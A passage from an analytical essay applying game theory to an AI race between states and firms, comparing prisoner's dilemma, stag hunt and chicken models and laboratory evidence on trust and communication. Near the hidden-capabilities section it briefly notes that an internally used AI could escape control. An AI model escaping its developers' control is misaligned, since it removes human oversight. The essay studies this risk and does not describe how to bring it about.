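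Extinction changes the calculation because it leaves no rival to be ahead of. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each, and extinction is worth −1,000 to each. A state that races while its rival holds back has a 20% chance of causing extinction and otherwise wins, so its expected payoff is −120 and its rival's is −200. If the state ignores its rival's payoff, it holds back, because racing is worth −120 and restraint is worth 60. If it subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, it still holds back, because racing is worth −20 and restraint is worth 30. If it subtracts all of its rival's payoff, it races, because racing is worth 80 and restraint is worth 0.

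A state that cared only about its position relative to its rival would race even at a 99% risk of extinction, since extinction would leave neither side ahead. It is hard to believe that any government has such preferences. Stein himself traced the concern with relative position largely to states' fear for their existence, and a state with that fear has no reason to accept a large risk of extinction to get ahead.

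The objection is stronger for disasters that a state could survive, because an accident or a limited war that hurt the rival more would still count as a relative gain. If governments believe that only superintelligence could destroy them both, concern for relative position is therefore a greater obstacle to a pace limit on present systems than to a ban on superintelligence. This counts against the earlier argument that a ban would be harder because both countries would have to give up the benefits of the technology.

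## At what level of risk does one game turn into the other?

Both camps accept that a higher risk of catastrophe makes racing less attractive, but they disagree about whether the risk is high enough to bring T, the payoff from racing alone, below R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Several formal models calculate how high the risk would have to be, and their results depend on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and on whose racing would cause it.

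### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. Two states choose whether to race for superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets 10, and a state that loses safely gets −6. If both hold back, each gets 4. A catastrophe is worth −50 to both, and its probability is p if one side races and q if both do. A lone racer wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race safely, each wins half the time, which is worth 2 on average. The expected payoffs are:

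- T = 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p
- R = 4
- P = 2(1 − q) − 50q = 2 − 52q
- S = −6(1 − p) − 50p = −6 − 44p

R is greater than T when 4 > 10 − 60p, that is, when p is above 10%. If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing when p is below 10% and by holding back too when p is above it.

If its rival races, a state's better reply depends on how P compares with S. Racing is better as long as q is below (8 + 44p)/52, which is about 20% when p is 5% and 28% when p is 15%. Together, the two comparisons produce four games.

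| p | q | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 7 | 4 | −1.6 | −8.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 20% | 1 | 4 | −8.4 | −12.6 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 25% | 7 | 4 | −11 | −8.2 | Chicken |
| 15% | 30% | 1 | 4 | −13.6 | −12.6 | Harmony |

The 10% threshold is the gain from winning instead of sharing restraint (10 − 4 = 6), divided by the gap between a safe win and a catastrophe (10 + 50 = 60). If a catastrophe were worth −500, the threshold would fall to 1.2%. If mutual restraint were worth 0 instead of 4, it would rise to 17%. In that case, both states would also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint when q was below about 4%, and the game would be deadlock.

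*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the value of mutual restraint at 0 and gets a similar rule. The game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. One reader of the post replied that victory might be worth much more than this suggests, at least to an individual leader, because building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who thought so would prefer restraint only at a higher risk of disaster.

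### The risk that the second racer adds

Consider a state whose rival is already racing. By joining in, it improves its average result in a safe race from −6 to 2, but it also raises the probability of catastrophe from p to q. The difference between its two payoffs is

P − S = 8(1 − q) − 44(q − p)

where 44 is the gap between losing safely and a catastrophe. The second term depends on the added risk, q − p. In the stag hunt and harmony rows of the table, a single racer is equally dangerous. The games differ because the second racer adds 5 percentage points of risk in one and 15 in the other.

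If the second racer adds no risk, racing remains the better reply to racing at any level of danger short of certainty. With p and q both at 90%, P is −44.8 and S is −45.6. The game is still a stag hunt, but racing is now the better choice only if a state is more than 98% sure that its rival will race.

How much risk a second racer adds depends on how catastrophes happen. If only the winner's system can cause one, and competition does not make developers more careless, q equals p. If each project has its own independent risk, q is 2p − p², and the worked example is a prisoner's dilemma below 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and about 15%, and harmony above that. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, but its author says in the comments that if a loser's AI could also cause disaster, harmony would replace the stag hunt at high levels of risk. If competition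 makes both sides hurry, q could rise even further above p, and the game could be chicken even when a lone racer would be fairly safe.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) assumes that the danger is the same whichever of two states deploys AGI first. Each state can deploy now or let its rival do so, and both suffer the same loss if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. Because a state faces the same expected loss whether it leads or follows, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when it deploys.

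Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, that deployment costs 10 and that the winner takes everything. A state will deploy ahead of its rival once AGI is worth 12.5. But if a catastrophe costs 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, that threshold rises to 262.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the threshold the "suicide region", because states deploy there despite an expected loss.

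In Tan's model, a state that waits expects its rival to deploy, so mutual restraint is not an available outcome and this result depends on P and S, not on T and R. Tan distinguishes this situation from the one in RAND's model, where the states choose before the race has begun. Both results can hold, because the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can make two states willing to keep an agreement but fail to stop them once each is convinced that the other is about to deploy.

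The cancellation also fails if a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of alignment at 90% for its own system and 70% for the rival's, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. Deploying first is then worth an extra 20, because it prevents the more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the state would deploy even an AGI that had no other value. The premium grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so a state that fears a worse one has more reason to deploy first.

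This kind of self-confidence can also change the game in the worked example. Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and that each state puts the risk at 5% for its own system and 30% for its rival's. Each state's payoffs are then T = 7, R = 4, P = −6.1 and S = −19.2, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who averaged the two estimates would get 17.5% and wrongly expect a stag hunt.

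### Unequal rivals

In these examples the two sides are equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Their model of two states has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic resources.
- The winner's advantage, w, runs from 0, when second place is as good as first, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
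- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence does to both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is meant to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas one of the states always wins, so this variable really determines how reliably the more capable one does.

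Each state either races or pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by a factor m, which is 4.5 when uncertainty is low (0.1) and 2.1 when it is moderate (0.2).

Let y be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

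C > (w / 0.15) × (1 − 1/m) × y − 1

If the rival races, the state does better by pausing when

C > (0.85w / 0.15) × (m − 1) × y − 1

The first condition compares R with T, and the second compares S with P. The table applies them to three sizes of lead, assuming the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

| Value that C must exceed for | No lead (50%) | Small lead (73%) | Large lead (88%) |
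|---|---|---|---|
| The leader to pause if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | None needed |
| The leader to pause if the laggard races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| The laggard to pause if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The laggard to pause if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both sides race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, only mutual pausing is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

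Two equal states are in Preemption if C is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. If one state has a small lead, the Trust range shrinks to between 2.8 and 4.3. Below 2.8, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in reply. If C is between 0.4 and 2.8, the leader would have kept an agreement to pause, so this is the mixed pair of stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

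Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79%, Subversion replaces Trust. With the large lead in the table, Subversion occurs for values of C from 1.4 to 3.6. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% if both pause to 38% if it races alone. Even then, the leader has a 62% chance, which is high enough to make pausing worthwhile.

The two states behave differently because the leader can reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than the laggard can by holding back. When only the laggard races, the probability of catastrophe is 38% of 15%, or about 6%. If the leader joins in, it rises to 15%. If the leader is already racing, it will almost certainly win, so the laggard adds less than half a percentage point by joining.

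But laggards do not always gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. It cuts corners on safety if the rivalry is intense and the gap is small enough for a gamble to succeed. In that case, shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, which counts against a leader's hope of making the world safer by extending its lead.

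In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, however, the value of C that would make the laggard pause keeps rising as it falls further behind, towards a limit of about 4.2. In their model a racer endangers the world only if it wins, so a laggard with almost no chance of winning adds almost no danger by racing.

The model's 15% risk deserves caution. It comes from surveys of AI researchers about AI in general, but it should represent the extra danger of racing instead of pausing. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. If racing added only 5%, two equal states would need a C of 2.9 to reach Trust, up from 1.6, and Safe Harmony would begin at 5.2 instead of 8.9. The boundaries also depend on other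 variables, such as uncertainty. At the original 15%, two equal states with moderate uncertainty enter Trust at 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2.

The model's other assumption is that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. Each has the same chance of winning as if both had raced. Roussel and colleagues describe this pause as a moratorium on superintelligence, but it more closely resembles a shared safety standard. Neither state gives up the benefits of the technology, so mutual pausing is always better than mutual racing, and deadlock cannot occur.

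Their essay for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven describes a moratorium as stable once the expected payoff from racing becomes negative, but their formulas give a lower threshold. Between equal states in a winner-takes-all race, racing alone has a negative expected payoff only when C is above 5.7, while mutual pausing is stable at 1.6. The thresholds differ because a state deciding whether to keep an agreement compares the payoff from racing with the payoff from the agreement, which is more than zero. The essay does not claim that governments have crossed the threshold, and it interprets current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing.

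### Firms that can respond to each other

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed v that is slower than the firms' top speed.

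A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or increases as the frontier advances, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm that develops at full speed raises its own profit at rate a and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate b.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance with it at speed v. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are so far above it that waiting would take too long, they keep racing.

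A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader chooses its best response, which may be to slow down at once, race a little longer first, or never slow down.

Whether these patterns are equilibria depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. If the hazard rises as the race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. There are three regions:

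- If the hazard is below (1 − v)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − v)(a − b) and (1 − v)a, both patterns are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − v)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A firm that paces gives up a fraction 1 − v of its speed. If it slows down alone, it loses profit growth of (1 − v)a. If both firms pace, each loses (1 − v)(a − b), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. If the hazard they avoid is smaller than that, both prefer to race.

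These regions do not correspond exactly to the games described earlier, because the firms can respond to each other. Suppose instead that each firm had to commit at the start to racing or pacing forever. Let a be 20% a year, b 10% and v one half, and let the firms discount the future at 30% a year. Both firms start at the safety threshold, and the hazard is constant above it. The two boundaries are then 5% and 10% a year. Payoffs are measured in years of initial profit.

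| Hazard per year | T | R | P | S | Game if choices are fixed | Equilibrium patterns if firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 7.5% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 12.5% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | Stag hunt | Pacing |

At a hazard of 2.5%, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to pace. At 7.5%, each firm would like to race while the other paces. But if its rival would see this and speed up immediately, a firm can't get the payoff from racing alone (T), so it must choose between pacing together (4.0) and racing together (3.6). Each firm will therefore pace if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. If neither could respond to the other's choice, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

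At 12.5%, a firm prefers to pace even if its rival would never respond. Racing also stops being an equilibrium, because any firm that gained a lead would want to slow down for a while. A leader can remove the danger by itself because it alone determines the frontier. When firms are level, the frontier keeps advancing as long as one of them races, which is why P is still above S in the table.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed. If v were 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Stafford and colleagues warn of an opposite effect, called risk compensation. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt the competitors to deploy them. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how fast safety improves and the second how safe a given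 technology is.

In both *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and the Subversion world, a laggard may race while the leader holds back. In Subversion, the laggard is gambling on a dangerous victory. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, a follower below the safety threshold adds no danger by catching up, and the two firms then pace together. A laggard that is still racing may therefore later join the leader in restraint.

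The leader has to give up its lead for this to happen. In the middle region of hazard, it will do so only if it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In one example from that region, Fudenberg and Koh let the leader pace until a rival that never slows down has caught up, and then race again. This is worth 0.340 to the leader, in units of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets from racing throughout, so it races. An American government that regarded its lead over China as its main protection might find such a bargain hard to accept, even if it expected China to keep its side.

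### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag, d, between development and release. Until release, a rival cannot see the new system, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for a time d. When its rival starts racing too, the firm keeps the lead it has built up, unlike a cheat in RAND's repeated model.

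If the hazard is in the middle region, joint pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers in the table and a constant hazard h, the condition is

(0.15 + h) × d ≤ ln[(T − P) / (T − R)]

which has the same form as Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal. The longest workable lag is about ten months when the hazard is 6% a year, 2.7 years when it is 7.5% and six years when it is 9%. More danger permits a longer lag because it brings T closer to R, so there is less to gain from cheating. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, including the discount rate, these lags would be a tenth as long. Ten months would become about one.

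Pacing is impossible at any lag when risk is below the middle region, but possible at every lag when risk is above it, because a firm would then not want to race even if nobody ever found out. Once capabilities are hidden, however, mutual racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every level of risk, because a firm that slows down alone does not stop its rival from pushing the frontier forward, and the rival learns of the slowdown only later.

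Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. They assume that danger begins at release, which is doubtful because an AI that a company uses internally could also escape control. A firm that recognised this danger would find secret racing less attractive, but secret racing would also expose rivals to a risk they could not see.

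In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never start again. As long as each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from developing further. In one example, a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two active rivals might continue until 3.5, when the hazard is nearly twice as high. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind and remain in danger until its rival noticed.

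### Which assumptions produce the differences

In all the models that allow mutual restraint, it becomes easier to sustain as catastrophe becomes more likely or more damaging. There is usually a middle range of risk in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so a higher estimate of the danger can make an agreement possible without making it certain. None of these models requires catastrophe to be more likely than not for mutual restraint to be stable. The game doesn't change at the same percentage in every model, because each threshold depends on the values the players attach to winning, restraint and catastrophe.

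At low risk, the models differ because restraint means different things in them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn less while they pace, so they may prefer to race together. The states in Roussel and colleagues' model lose nothing by pausing together, so at low risk they are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a deadlock. A government that wanted the benefits of AI soon would be more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

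When risk is high, the outcome depends on whether a player can reduce the danger by holding back while its rival races. In the worked example, restraint becomes dominant when the second racer adds enough risk. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader reduces the danger considerably by pausing, because a pause makes a racing state less likely to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms cannot reduce it alone when they are level, and Tan's states cannot reduce it at all. To identify the game, a government would therefore need to estimate both the total risk from AI and how much of that risk would remain if it stopped and its rival did not.

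More competitors make restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate software engineering for AI research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company counts only the harm that its speed does to its own prospects. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison shows the effect of competition and is not a forecast. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but not to that pace.

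Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff. Two governments would avoid some of this pressure if they could control every company on their territory, but not if they left those companies free to compete.

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and only suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In a disaster, the firms lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain when wider losses are taken into account, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives would have more reason to pace. But a government may also value a lead for military reasons, and a military advantage need not grow as steadily as the profits in the model.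 If most of that advantage came at the end of the race, a short period of hidden progress could be worth far more to a state than to a firm in the model.

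## If it is a stag hunt, is mutual reassurance enough?

In a stag hunt neither side wants to exploit the other, but convincing each other of this does not guarantee restraint. A rival that prefers mutual restraint may still race out of fear, so a player also has to judge how likely the rival is to hold back. Stein, by contrast, argued that knowing each other's preferences would be enough for the players to converge on the outcome both like best.

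### How much trust does restraint require?

Let p be the probability that player A assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint gives A an average of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing gives pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p(R − T) is at least (1 − p)(P − S), which means that

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A loses P − S if it holds back while B races, and R − T if it races while B holds back. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, these losses are 2 and 1, so A should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will.

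The threshold varies widely among the stag hunts in the AI literature. It is about 11% with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, and 80% in the RAND model example where racing brings a danger of 30. A reassuring speech might be enough in the first case but not in the second.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the same comparison to define risk dominance. They asked what a player would do if it thought the other player was equally likely to choose either option. When both sides have the same payoffs, mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the threshold is below one half, and mutual racing is if the threshold is above one half.

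B faces the same calculation, so A's trust in B should depend on how much B trusts A, and on what B thinks A believes about B. Doubts at any of these levels can matter, even if both sides know almost exactly what the payoffs are. "Global games" model this situation by assuming that each player sees the payoffs with a small error. Yildiz's lecture slides, *Global Games*, include an example that fits the choice between restraint and racing. Racing is worth 0 whatever the other side does. Restraint is worth θ if the other side also holds back and θ − 1 if the other side races. Racing is dominant if θ is below 0, and restraint is dominant if θ is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1 − θ.

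Suppose that each side estimates θ with a tiny error. A side whose estimate is just above 0 would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But the rival's estimate may well be below 0, in which case the rival will race, so this side races too. A side with a slightly higher estimate can foresee this, so it also races. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to one half, where a side needs only a 50% chance that its rival will hold back. Similar reasoning works downwards from the highest estimates, where restraint is dominant. Each side therefore races if its estimate is below one half and holds back if it is above, as slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also state. If θ is 0.3 and both estimates are within 0.01 of it, both sides race, even though both know that they are in a stag hunt and that mutual restraint would be better for both.

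*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the general result for games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players' reasoning forces them to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

In RAND's example, where the gain from racing (g) is 24, the game is a stag hunt once the danger (k) is above 24. But if the two governments' estimates of the danger differ slightly, the same chain of reasoning rules out restraint until k reaches 48, where the trust threshold, g/k, falls to one half. Above 48, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because no level of danger in that model makes restraint dominant, so no similar chain of reasoning can start from high danger and rule out racing.

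### What do people do in the laboratory?

Few people would follow such a long chain of reasoning. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested how well the trust threshold and risk dominance predict what people choose. They combined data on 970 participants from eight earlier experiments and ran new ones. In the main new experiment, 70 students played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round and no chance to talk. Mutual cooperation was always worth 90 points (R) and mutual defection 60 (P), while T and S varied. The table gives six of the games, with cooperation described as restraint.

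| T | S | Trust needed | Chose restraint in round 1 | Chose restraint in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Restraint was generally more common when it required less trust, and the differences grew with experience. Risk dominance predicted restraint less reliably. In the last round, only 40% chose restraint in the third game, where it was risk-dominant, compared with 50% in the fifth, where it was not. Groups could also diverge under identical payoffs. In a game that required 43% trust, restraint rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

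Participants cooperated more when they played only one game per round. In one such game, restraint reached high levels even though it required 62% trust. A government deciding about AI has many other dealings with its rival, and the experiments do not show whether these dealings would make restraint more or less likely.

In eight of the 16 games, T was below P, so a player who raced did better if the partner also raced. That would be odd in an AI race, where a racer normally wants its rival to hold back. In the other eight, T was above P, and by the last round a majority chose restraint in only one.

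Larger groups do much worse. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and was paid according to that number and the lowest number in the group. This is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. In the version used in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, everyone earned 90 cents if all chose 7, but a player who chose 7 lost 30 cents if anyone chose 1. Choosing 1 guaranteed 30 cents. In the original experiment, 12 of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner reached the best outcome, but in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one person chose 1 in every round after the third.

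Weber found a way around this by starting with pairs and gradually adding people until there were 12. When the newcomers had seen the group's record, several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. When newcomers had not seen the record, the lowest choice fell to 1 in every group, as it did in all five groups that started with 12 members. Restraint among AI companies might likewise be easier to build from a small group with a visible record. But an AI company outside an agreement could harm those inside it by continuing to race, whereas the people waiting to join Weber's groups could not harm those already playing.

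### Can fear of a rare hostile rival cause a race?

Participants in these experiments could read their partner's payoffs on a screen, but governments have to infer a rival's preferences, partly from preparations that may be defensive. This is why the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, can set peaceful states against each other. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises Jervis's argument that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive preparations look different from defensive ones. If defence has the advantage, a state loses less by holding back alone, so S is higher and restraint requires less trust. If the two kinds of preparation look different, a state can protect itself without appearing hostile. They are hard to tell apart in AI if, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, its civilian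 and military uses are often functionally identical.

Jervis thought that such spirals occur partly because governments do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that governments can end up in an arms race even if they understand the situation perfectly. In its model, two states each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how serious the drawbacks of doing so would be for itself, but not for the other. These drawbacks may be political or moral as well as financial.

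Suppose that peace is worth 0 to each state, being unarmed against an armed rival is worth −10, and arming when the rival does not is worth 0.4 minus the cost of arming. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A state whose cost is below 0.4 is hostile, meaning that it prefers to arm whatever its rival does. Only 5% of states are hostile, and the other 95% have the preferences of a stag hunt.

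A state that expects its rival to arm with probability q does better by arming if its own cost of arming is below 0.4(1 − q) + 10q. Because 5% of states are hostile, q is at least 5%, so any state with a cost below 0.88 arms. Including the hostile states, that is 11% of states. But if a rival is 11% likely to arm, states with somewhat higher costs arm too, which raises the probability again. The share of states that arm rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. In the only equilibrium, both states always arm, although there is a 90% chance that neither is hostile.

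The process depends on having states at every level of reluctance. If 5% of states were hostile and all the others had costs close to 5, fear of the hostile states would not persuade any others to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, describe another barrier, which is that a state may be so averse to arming that it would not arm even against an armed rival. If costs ranged from 0 to 12 in the example, one state in six would be like this, and the share of states that arm would settle at 17%. The mere possibility that a government would hold back on AI even if its rival raced could therefore make its rivals less afraid.

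Baliga and Sjöström also find that the fear cannot spread in this way if everyone knows one side's preferences. Suppose state B's cost of arming is public. State A then knows whether it has reason to fear B, and B only has to worry about the 5% chance that A is hostile. B can hold back if its cost is at least 0.88, which is true 89% of the time, and A can then hold back too unless it is hostile. Making one government's preferences public could help a great deal, even if the other's remained secret.

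These results also blur the distinction between the two games. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes the prisoner's dilemma as an extreme form of the stag hunt or chicken, in which the players have become so hostile that aggression is their dominant strategy. A government with stag hunt preferences may still need to prepare for a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences.

### When does talk help?

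In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that two players who fear each other may achieve nothing by promising to hold back. As long as T is greater than P, a player who intends to race still wants the other to hold back. It therefore has the same reason to promise restraint as a player who means it, so the other player can't learn its intentions from the promise.

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, contrast this with the view of another economist, Joseph Farrell. Farrell pointed out that if a player convinces the other that it will hold back, the other will do best to hold back too, which gives the first player a reason to keep its word. Aumann's objection is that a player who has already decided to race can make the same promise. Farrell accepted this logic for players who decide what to do before they decide what to say, but he found it less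 clear for those who speak first.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared two games. In the first, T and P were equal, so a player who raced did not care what the partner did, and Aumann's argument does not apply. In the second, T was larger, as it would normally be in an AI race, and the argument does apply. The experiment had eight sessions of 20 people, who played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In half of the sessions, both partners first announced what they intended to do, but neither had to keep to it.

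| | T equals P | T exceeds P |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (R, T, P, S) | 1,000, 800, 800, 0 | 1,000, 900, 700, 0 |
| Trust needed | 80% | 87.5% |
| Mutual restraint without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Mutual restraint with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Agreements on restraint that both kept | 93% | 25% |

People promised restraint about equally often in the two games, but kept their promises much less often in the second. Given how others behaved in that game, promising restraint and then racing was the most profitable strategy. The result supports Aumann, but imperfectly, because the second game also required slightly more trust. A message that made people 85% sure their partner would show restraint would have been enough to justify restraint in the first game but not in the second.

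Truthful messages did not guarantee restraint either. In a third game, Clark and colleagues set T below P, so a player who intended to race had no reason to hide it. Players announced that they would race about half the time. When both partners announced this, they both raced 21 times out of 22, so talk often helped them settle on the worse equilibrium.

Results from other experiments are more hopeful but inconsistent. Cooper and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, tested one-way and two-way messages in a game with the same payoffs as Clark and colleagues' first. According to Ellingsen and Östling, pairs reached the best outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 91% when both could. A later experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton used somewhat different payoffs, and two-way messages did worse than one-way messages (34% against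 52%). In a third experiment, by Duffy and Feltovich, one-way messages raised the rate from 61% to 84%. Talk usually helps, but how much depends heavily on the payoffs.

Talk can also help in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed. Before deciding whether to arm, each state sends a message, "Dove" or "Hawk". The table describes an equilibrium in which the messages carry information. Its shares come from the example above, in which 5% of states are hostile.

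| Type of state | Share | Message | If both say "Dove" | If both say "Hawk" | If the messages differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 19% | Dove | Arms | – | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 17% | Hawk | – | Holds back | Arms |
| Normal | 64% | Dove | Holds back | – | Arms |

Fairly tough states call themselves hawks, even though they may then hold back, because they most want to know what their rival will do. A state that says "Hawk" can predict its rival's choice from the rival's message and match it. A very tough state would rather say "Dove" and arm against a trusting rival. Normal states know that some of the doves are lying, but they accept the risk because the fairly tough states have revealed themselves, which leaves fewer states to fear among the doves.

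In the most peaceful equilibrium of this kind, both states hold back 44% of the time, whereas without messages they never do. If the gain from arming alone fell from 0.4 to 0.04, so that only 0.5% of states were hostile, both would hold back 73% of the time. This share approaches 100% only when hostile states are extremely rare. Another equilibrium always exists in which both sides ignore the messages and arm.

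Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of these behaviours. In 1912 Britain tried to avert a naval race with Germany through friendly talks, and Winston Churchill proposed a pause in warship building for 1913. Germany took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the agreement. The British took the risk, knowing that they could not easily assess Germany's strength. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the 1963 test ban.

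Third parties can use talk to make matters worse. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who wants A to be aggressive and knows how hawkish its leader is. The extremist makes a public provocation when this would tip A's leader into aggression. Country B expects that and becomes more aggressive, which gives A's leader a reason to do the same. Staying silent also does harm, because B may infer that A's leader was hawkish enough to need no prompting. Neither leader can safely ignore the extremist if they expect the other to react. Public calls to win an AI race could have a similar effect if a foreign government took them as evidence of what its rival was about to do.

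### When is a concession more convincing than a promise?

A promise is easy to make, so an insincere state can copy it. A concession that hurts the state making it may be harder to copy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that such a concession can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He applies the idea to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

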